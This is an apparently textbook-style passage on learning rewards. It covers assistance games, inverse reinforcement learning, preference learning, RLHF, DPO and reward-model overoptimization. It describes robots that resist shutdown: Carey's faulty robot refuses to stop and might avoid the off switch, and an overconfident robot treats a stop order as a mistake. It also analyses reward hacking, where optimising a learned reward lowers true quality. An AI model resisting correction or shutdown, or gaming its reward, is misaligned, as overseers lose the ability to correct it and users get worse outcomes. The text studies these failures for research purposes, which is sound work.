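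Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game that a human and an assistant repeat many times, while the human's preference may change from round to round. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies, but their algorithms run in polynomial time. Over enough rounds, the algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The guarantee requires a human who can score results, because the assistant must see the reward after every round. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that can be solved exactly, because a single well-chosen human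 action reveals the goal.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

The designer still has to specify the prior and the evidence model, and either can be wrong. In the two-path example, β = 1 made the robot 88 per cent sure that the designer disliked grass. With β = 3, the same written reward would make it 99.8 per cent sure, and the robot can't tell from that reward which value of β is right.

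An incomplete set of candidates is a more serious problem. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, so a candidate that starts at zero, or that nobody included, stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the owner keeps signed papers and throws the rest away, but the robot has no feature for signatures. It has two equally probable candidates, that the owner keeps 90 per cent of all piles or 10 per cent. The owner then keeps six piles out of ten. The odds in favour of the first candidate are

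$$\frac{0.9^6 \times 0.1^4}{0.1^6 \times 0.9^4} = 81$$

so the robot is nearly 99 per cent sure of something false. After 60 piles out of 100 the odds exceed 10¹⁹. More evidence has made the robot surer, and a surer robot has less reason to defer. If the owner now tells it to stop, the model treats the order as a mistake.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an off switch may not help. In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1, but one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. That robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, when the most a game can yield is 2. Telling the faulty robot to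 shut down achieves nothing, because it calculates that shutting down is worse. Hard-coding it to obey the switch raises the human's average to 0.9, unless the robot can find a way to avoid the situation in which the switch works.

### Replies to the objection

Writing down a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one is easier than identifying the true one. For example, "any ten weights between −1 and 1" describes every reward with ten weights in that range. A prior over these candidates can therefore have a closed form even when the right reward does not.

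The robot still has to get the missing information. In the earlier case with a million groups of outcomes, a safe proxy needed about 4 million bits. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so the owner would have to answer about 4 million questions unless the robot could also learn about similar cases from each answer. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the robot can do this because human values have a rational structure that lets an observer infer some of them from others. For example, a person who values their health probably values clean water too.

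Designers can also learn the prior and the evidence model from data. Laidlaw and colleagues took their goals from a collection of houses and based their model of the builder partly on recordings of five people. Assistants trained on the assumption that people plan almost perfectly tended to do worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let a language model propose the candidates and revise them during the conversation, so nobody has to fix the set in advance. These methods make it less likely that the set leaves out something ordinary. They still rely on the data or the language model to cover what the user wants, and an intention that the language model never proposes does not affect the decision.

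A robot can sometimes detect that its candidates are wrong. If the owner kept 90 per cent of piles, the chance of discarding four or more out of ten would be about 1.3 per cent, so the robot has reason to doubt its whole set. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) develops such a check. A robot that adopts the candidate best supported by its orders should nearly always obey the first order, so if it calculates that it should disobey, it is probably missing a feature. The same paper finds that missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra ones make it more obedient. A designer in doubt should therefore include more features. Extra features require more computation, however, and Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and every possible value function is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which can introduce new errors.

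These replies assume a true objective exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. If some values can't be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, then the person's preferences violate completeness, and every candidate utility function in the robot's set is wrong in the same way. The paper grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches. But an owner may decline to choose between two outcomes because neither is better and they aren't equally good. No utility function predicts that response, so the robot will record it as indifference or noise.

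## Learning a reward from expert behaviour

Many people can do a task well without being able to write down a reward for it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They could still demonstrate their driving to a learner. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats such demonstrations as evidence about the reward the expert is pursuing.

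### Copying actions or inferring the reward

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. A supervised learning algorithm trains on pairs of situations and expert actions, and learns to predict what the expert would do in a given situation. This requires no reward and no planning, and it can work well if the learner faces the same situations as the expert.

Copying an expert's policy can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a delivery driver always turns left at a junction to cross a bridge, and the bridge closes. A copy of the driver's policy would still turn left, but a learner that had inferred the driver's goals, saving time and avoiding tolls, could plan a new route. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even slight changes in the environment are likely to make a copied policy unusable, while the reward still applies.

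A reward can also be much more compact than a policy. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, where the reward depended only on the region. A full policy for this grid lists 16,384 actions, but the reward has only 64 numbers. Their learner came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations than learners that copied actions. However, it had the advantage of being given the locations of the regions and the probability that each move would fail, which a learner that copies actions doesn't need.

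How accurate a learned reward must be depends on its purpose. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a wrong reward does no harm in imitation as long as it helps the learner behave like the expert. But if an assistant has to find out what somebody wants, the reward it learns must be correct.

### Rewards that make the expert optimal

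Ng and Russell put the problem in mathematical form in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, takes the expert's policy π to be optimal and asks which rewards would make it so. If the reward depends only on the current state, actions differ only in where they lead. The policy is therefore optimal if, in every state s, the expert's action leads to states that are at least as valuable on average as those any other action a leads to:

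$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

These are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, like those Abel and colleagues used to find rewards for Alice.

Suppose an agent in room A or B can stay where it is or move to the other room, and the expert always goes to room B and stays there. The inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 1 for B and 0 for A satisfy this, but so do −5 and −6, or 0 and 0. As Abel and Herrmann point out in *Reward* (2025), every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so the zero reward fits any expert.

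Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from worse ones. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule assigns a reward of 1 to B and −1 to A. It excludes the zero reward, but nothing in the expert's behaviour shows that the expert dislikes A that much.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by aiming for the expert's performance instead of the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. Let μ(π) be the discounted number of times each feature occurs under policy π. The value of the policy is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature counts have the same value, whatever the weights are. If the counts differ slightly and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1,

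$$|\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,| \;\le\; \lVert \mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert$$

where π_E is the expert's policy and the right-hand side is the distance between the two lists of counts. Suppose the expert's counts are 6 and 2, and the learner's are 5.9 and 2.1. The distance is about 0.14, so the learner's value is within 0.14 of the expert's under every permitted reward, including the true one.

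Their algorithm finds such a policy in rounds:

1. Start a list with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the list contains at least one policy for each permitted choice of weights that does nearly as well as the expert under those weights. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature counts close to the expert's.

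Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Their bound on the amount of data is cautious. With 15 features, γ = 0.9 and values of up to 10, about 19,000 demonstrations would be enough to come within 1 point of the expert with 95 per cent confidence. In a driving simulator with 15 features, two minutes of driving were enough for the learner to pick up the demonstrator's style. These are three of the five styles they tried:

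| Style | Expert's share of time in collision | Learner's share | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

The weights distinguish a driver who wants to crash from one who ignores the traffic, although both crash. Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees only the learner's performance, not that the weights will make this distinction. They also chose the policies by inspection.

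### Maximum-entropy IRL

Experts are rarely consistent. Suppose a driver takes the main road on 75 per cent of days and a back road on the rest. If the driver always chooses optimally, the two roads must have exactly equal value, but equal values would fit any other split just as well.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead model the expert as choosing each path ζ with some probability P(ζ). Many sets of probabilities match the expert's average features, written f̃. They choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P ln P, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. This adds no preference between paths beyond what the features require. To find it, we maximise

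$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)-1\Big)$$

where f_ζ lists the feature counts of path ζ. The multipliers θ and λ enforce the two constraints, that the features match and that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + λ = 0, and therefore

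$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

For the driver with two roads, Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} = e^{R(\text{main}) - R(\text{back})}, \qquad R(\text{main}) - R(\text{back}) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

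Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so 1.10 and 0 fit as well as 101.10 and 100. If the main road is five minutes quicker and nothing else about the roads matters, each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.22. If a third road opens that is five minutes slower than the back road, the model predicts a split of 69, 23 and 8 per cent between the main, back and new roads.

The algorithm finds the weights by comparing the expert's average features with the averages the model predicts. If the weight on travel time starts at zero, the model predicts an even split, and its average trip is longer than the driver's. The algorithm then lowers the weight until the predicted split reaches 75 to 25. In environments without randomness, this search can't get stuck at a poor local optimum.

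### The sum over all paths

Calculating the predicted features requires Z, which is a sum over every possible path. With three choices at each junction, there are about 3.5 billion paths through 20 junctions and about 7 × 10²³ through 50.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards. For each place s, they calculate the sum for all the paths that start there:

$$Z_s = \sum_a e^{R(s)}\, Z_{s'}$$

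where s′ is the place that action a leads to. This resembles the Bellman equation, with a sum in place of the maximum. Paths that merge share the rest of the calculation, so the work grows with the number of road segments and steps instead of the number of paths. However, the algorithm must repeat the calculation each time it changes the weights. It also needs a list of all the states, which is impractical for a robot that sees through a camera. Many newer methods therefore train a neural network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and use its output as the reward.

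In environments with randomness, the exact calculation is generally intractable even on a small map, so Ziebart and colleagues assume that chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, drops this assumption by letting each choice depend only on what the expert has seen so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL.

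Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and the reward used 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They used a fifth of the trips for training and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. To save time, they considered only a fixed set of reasonably good paths.

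| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips predicted at least 90 per cent correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Largest margin over other routes | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Driver chooses turn by turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements were statistically significant but modest, since simply assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicted most of the distance.

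### What behaviour can't reveal

A noisy expert reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. If a driver takes the main road every day, the learner can infer only that it's better. If the driver takes it 75% of the time and another road the rest, the learner can also infer how much better it is, provided the model of the noise is right. Even when that model is exactly right and the learner knows the whole policy, some differences between rewards remain hidden, as Skalse and Abate (2024) describe in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Two rewards then produce the same noisy behaviour only if they differ by a potential-based term, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Neither change affects the ranking of policies, so the inferred reward ranks them all correctly.

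That ranking may be wrong in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y gives the action the same average reward as 0.5 for each, so the expert's behaviour doesn't show which is right. If the probability of X is 0.9 in another environment, the action is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second.

Demonstrations in several environments can resolve this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that a noisy expert's behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant. Different discount factors help because a potential-based term that cancels out when γ is 0.9 does not cancel when γ is 0.5. Abel and Herrmann also mention the option of intervening to give the expert new tasks.

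Often a learner has demonstrations from only one environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what it should do elsewhere without any further information. It could pick one fitting reward and hope for the best, or plan for the worst case, but they prefer to average over a large set of fitting rewards. They show that this average has a closed form. For an optimal expert, the reward in each state the expert visits is

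$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert takes action } a \text{ in } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and for a noisy one it is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes that action. These formulas need the expert's policy, so they aren't closed forms in the looser sense, which excludes human data.

The average reward mostly leads the agent to imitate the expert. Lazzati and Metelli used it to plan on a grid where the arrow actions were reversed from the expert's grid, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policy still tended to repeat the expert's actions. Without further assumptions, IRL can come close to copying. The learner at the closed bridge did better only because it assumed that the driver cared about time and tolls rather than left turns.

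### When the model of the expert is wrong

Every IRL method assumes some link between what experts want and what they do. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. Suppose a driver takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. If drivers choose between whole paths, as in the maximum-entropy model, the separate route has a higher reward than each of the others by ln 2, or about 0.69. If they choose turn by turn, all three routes have the same reward, because the driver takes each option equally often at every junction.

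Skalse and Abate studied how far a wrong model can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distortion with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

This can happen in the two-road example. If the driver takes the main road on 501 days out of 1,000, the inferred difference in reward is 0.004 in favour of the main road. If the driver takes it on 499 days, the difference is 0.004 in favour of the back road. The two rewards are at distance 1, although the behaviour barely changed. The distance somewhat overstates the harm because it ignores how much is at stake, and a driver who is nearly indifferent loses little by taking either road.

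Other errors can matter more. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers a prize worth 5 now to a prize worth 14 in ten steps, which they discount to 4.9. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude that the later prize is worth at most 5.5. Similarly, if a driver usually takes a slow road because they don't know about a shortcut, the learner will infer that the driver likes the slow road, and more data will only strengthen that inference. An expert who knows a robot is watching may also behave differently to teach it, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

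*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how researchers can reduce these errors by adding detail to the model by hand or by learning the model from data. Skalse expects both approaches to produce more accurate models but doubts that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

### Preferences or irrationality

Learning the model of the expert from data is difficult because different models can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many pairs of R and p produce the same policy.

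Take someone who drinks coffee every morning. These pairs all fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Likes coffee | Chooses what the person likes best |
| Dislikes coffee | Chooses what the person likes least |
| Has no preferences | Always drinks coffee, whatever the reward |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a reward and planner together. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so a person who skilfully maximises R is about as simple to describe as one whose reward is −R and who skilfully minimises it.

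The pair with no preferences is even harder to exclude. Its program contains little more than the policy, and no pair that fits can be much shorter, because the policy can be computed from any such pair. A realistic account of a person would also have to specify their biases, including how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they would pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the realistic account is longer than the absurd ones. They argue for this informally, since a precise definition of "realistic" would already solve most of the problem.

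Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and the rival pairs all produce that same policy. An agent that acts on one of these rewards could lose at least half as much as the worst possible agent. The argument depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the realistic pair the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express operations such as reversing a sign in a few symbols.

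### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They see their result as a reason to look for a small set of these assumptions rather than give up on IRL.

The maximum-entropy model assumes that people are more likely to take paths they like, which rules out the explanation that a coffee drinker dislikes coffee. A short list of features rules out other absurd explanations. For example, a reward built from the 22 road features can't express "wants to turn left at this particular junction", so it can't simply restate what the driver did.

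But a normative assumption can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational. Two designers could therefore infer different rewards from the same person's behaviour.

Another possible reply is to give the learner richer evidence. If the driver on the slow road says "I wish I'd known about the shortcut", the learner has good reason to think the choice was a mistake. Learners can also combine demonstrations with people's comparisons between outcomes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, however, speech is also behaviour, and a planner that makes people always say the opposite of what they want would fit their statements too. The learner still has to assume that people are mostly sincere, but that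 assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and few people would dispute it.

### Experts who are still learning

Some recent work relaxes the assumption that the demonstrator is already an expert. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before realising they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that treated every early choice as considered would misjudge their taste.

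The paper studies two kinds of learner, one of which is a no-regret learner. Its average extra loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who predicts that the learner's latest action is the best one will do nearly as well as the learner. For example, if the learner loses a total of 100 points over 10,000 rounds, the observer loses at most 101. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee learning how good the other actions are, because a no-regret learner may reveal only its favourite action.

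A Boltzmann learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward, and its estimates improve over time. An observer can recover the differences between rewards from how often the learner has chosen each action, as in the two-road example. Suppose a new driver splits evenly between the roads for 100 days and then settles at 75 to 25. The reward difference calculated from the overall split is 0.97 after 1,000 days and 1.09 after 10,000 days, close to the true 1.10. The observer must know how noisy the learner is, and the guarantee doesn't cover learners whose mistakes don't fit this pattern.

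### Rewards inferred as readable code

A neural network that has learned a reward is hard to check. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward as a Python program instead. Unlike Eureka, which scored its candidates with a supplied fitness function, GRACE starts only from demonstrations and examples of random behaviour. It keeps the programs that are best at giving high values to states from the demonstrations and low values to states from the random behaviour. The language model then rewrites a program based on examples the program got wrong. In some tasks, GRACE also trains an agent on the best program so far and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes loopholes in the reward.

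Sapora and colleagues tested the method on BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks. With eight expert demonstrations per task, the programs learned to separate successful final states from others with perfect accuracy on new examples. The researchers then trained agents on these rewards. For comparison, they trained others on the true reward and with GAIL, an established neural-network method that was given 2,000 demonstrations per task.

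| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Place an object between two others | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| All levels together | 95% | 31% | 92% |

The figures are success rates. The matching-door task shows that a reward can distinguish success from failure perfectly and still be hard to learn from. Sapora and colleagues sometimes had the language model reshape a reward so that it rose steadily along the expert's path, which made learning faster.

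GRACE also reached perfect accuracy on recordings of people using the Clock app on Android phones. This test was easier than it sounds because the negative examples came from other apps, so a program could reject many just by recognising the wrong app. The method did worse with a simulated humanoid robot, where agents trained on its rewards scored about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with 6,500 for GAIL. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle with the long lists of numbers that describe the robot's state. A program that reads pixels directly would be even harder to write.

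The finished program is a closed form in the strict sense but not in the looser one, because finding it took demonstrations and, for each robot task, about 2,000 calls to a language model.

### Applying the idea to language models

Training a language model on good answers is a form of copying, because the model learns to make each word of those answers more probable. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would instead infer a reward under which those answers are good, then use that reward to train the model on its own attempts.

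Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, develop such a method for generative models in general. It chooses the reward for which a model trained by reinforcement learning gives the highest probability to the data. They solve one simple case exactly, where the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the reward depends on the squared distance between the model's output ŷ and the example y:

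$$r(\hat y, y) = -\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\,(\hat y - y)^2$$

λ sets how strongly training encourages varied outputs. The reward should penalise a deviation less when the data is noisier, and doubling σ cuts the penalty to a quarter. Benechehab and colleagues were motivated partly by language models, but they tested the method on classifying tabular data and on learning models of simulated environments, so their results don't show whether it would improve a language model.

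### Tasks without an expert

An inferred reward can make a learner better than its teacher. The driver in the two-road example takes the slower road a quarter of the time. An agent that copied the driver would make the same mistakes, but one that maximises the inferred reward always takes the quicker road.

However, demonstrations constrain the agent less the further it goes beyond what the expert did. They show how the expert traded off time and tolls on ordinary roads, but may contain no information about a shortcut the expert never considered. If the learned reward omits a feature that matters on that shortcut, the agent has the same problem as one with a badly written reward. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the agent will come close to the expert's performance, so their result doesn't cover such cases.

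For some tasks there is no expert to watch. Nobody can demonstrate a proof of an unproved theorem, or control all 29 joints of a humanoid robot by hand well enough to show it how to walk. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human errors and limited planning already restrict IRL to tasks that people find easy. In harder tasks, people may still be able to tell which of two attempts is better.

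## Learning a reward from preferences

Someone who could not steer a robot's joints through a somersault can still watch two short videos and pick the one that looks more like a somersault. A learning algorithm that receives only these choices needs a rule connecting them to rewards.

### From choices to numbers

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. If outcomes A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), a person picks A with probability

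$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Suppose people prefer A to B in 80 per cent of comparisons. Dividing the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} = e^{r(A)-r(B)}, \qquad r(A)-r(B) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

As with the driver's two roads, only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change how well they fit the choices. The constant can still affect an agent trained on the reward. If it is added at every step and the agent can decide when the task ends, a positive constant gives the agent a reason to prolong the task.

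With many outcomes, a neural network called a reward model predicts the rewards. Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss

$$L = -\sum \ln \sigma\big(\hat r(\text{preferred}) - \hat r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where r̂ is the network's prediction and the sum runs over all the comparisons. If A wins eight comparisons out of ten, a predicted gap of 0 gives a loss of 6.93, a gap of 3 gives 6.49, and a gap of 1.39 gives 5.00, the lowest possible. If A won all ten, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so designers usually add a penalty that keeps the network's predictions moderate.

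### Backflips from 900 comparisons

Researchers had trained agents on people's ratings and rankings for years, but mostly on simple tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern method. As the agent acts, a reward model predicts its rewards, and the agent learns from them. Meanwhile, a person compares pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and the reward model trains on the growing set of comparisons.

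A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright from 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour. On eight simulated robot tasks with known rewards, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Results on Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

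An agent can learn to backflip from a hand-coded reward. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes one, and an agent trained on it managed one more backflip than an agent trained on comparisons. Comparisons, however, let people teach the backflip without a formula for it.

The timing of the comparisons matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Early clips show only a beginner's play, so they reveal little about what a better player should do. *REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats reward learning as a bilevel problem, like the search for an optimal reward. The reward determines the agent's policy, and the policy determines which clips people compare.

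### Training language models

Developers adapted the method to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. Have it write pairs of answers to many prompts, and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer.
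3. Train a reward model on these choices.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from the model produced in the first step.

The model from the first step is the reference model, π_ref. The last step maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

for each prompt, where π(y) is the probability of answer y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily the designer penalises leaving the reference model.

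This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π_r into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_r(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from π_r, which is smallest when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore π_r.

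Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and their rewards are 1.39 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives A 80 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, it gives A 94 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.1 it almost never gives B.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers that are 100 fragments long. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing Z by solving the formula for the reward:

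$$r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt and so share the same Z, which cancels. Putting the difference into the loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning:

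$$L = -\sum \ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. If training has doubled the probability of y_w and halved that of y_l, the implied reward gap with β = 1 is ln 2 − ln ½ = ln 4, which corresponds to an 80 per cent chance that y_w is preferred. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

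*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the closed-form solution the key idea of DPO. This solution gives the best policy for a given reward r, but it can't derive r from what people want. Solving it for r doesn't help, because the designer would first need the policy that is best for people's true preferences, just as the perfect potential required the solution to the task. DPO learns from the same human comparisons as RLHF. A reward learned from them has no closed form in the looser sense, and it inherits any errors in the comparisons or in the model of how people choose.

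### Optimising a reward model too far

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and badly wrong on rare ones. The following numbers adapt an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The reference model gives a good answer 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 49 per cent of the time and a bad one 2 per cent of the time. People would accept these answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times this probability, plus 0.4 if the answer has an impressive but irrelevant style, which only the bad answer does. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad answer scores highest. The formula for π_r gives these results:

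| Penalty β | Share of bad answers | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because it replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Stronger optimisation favours the bad answer, so acceptability falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

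Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices, optimised a language model against each, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

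They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The average gold score then followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with a logarithm of d in place of the second d.

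Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the language model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

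DPO still has the problem, even though it drops the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for people's. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

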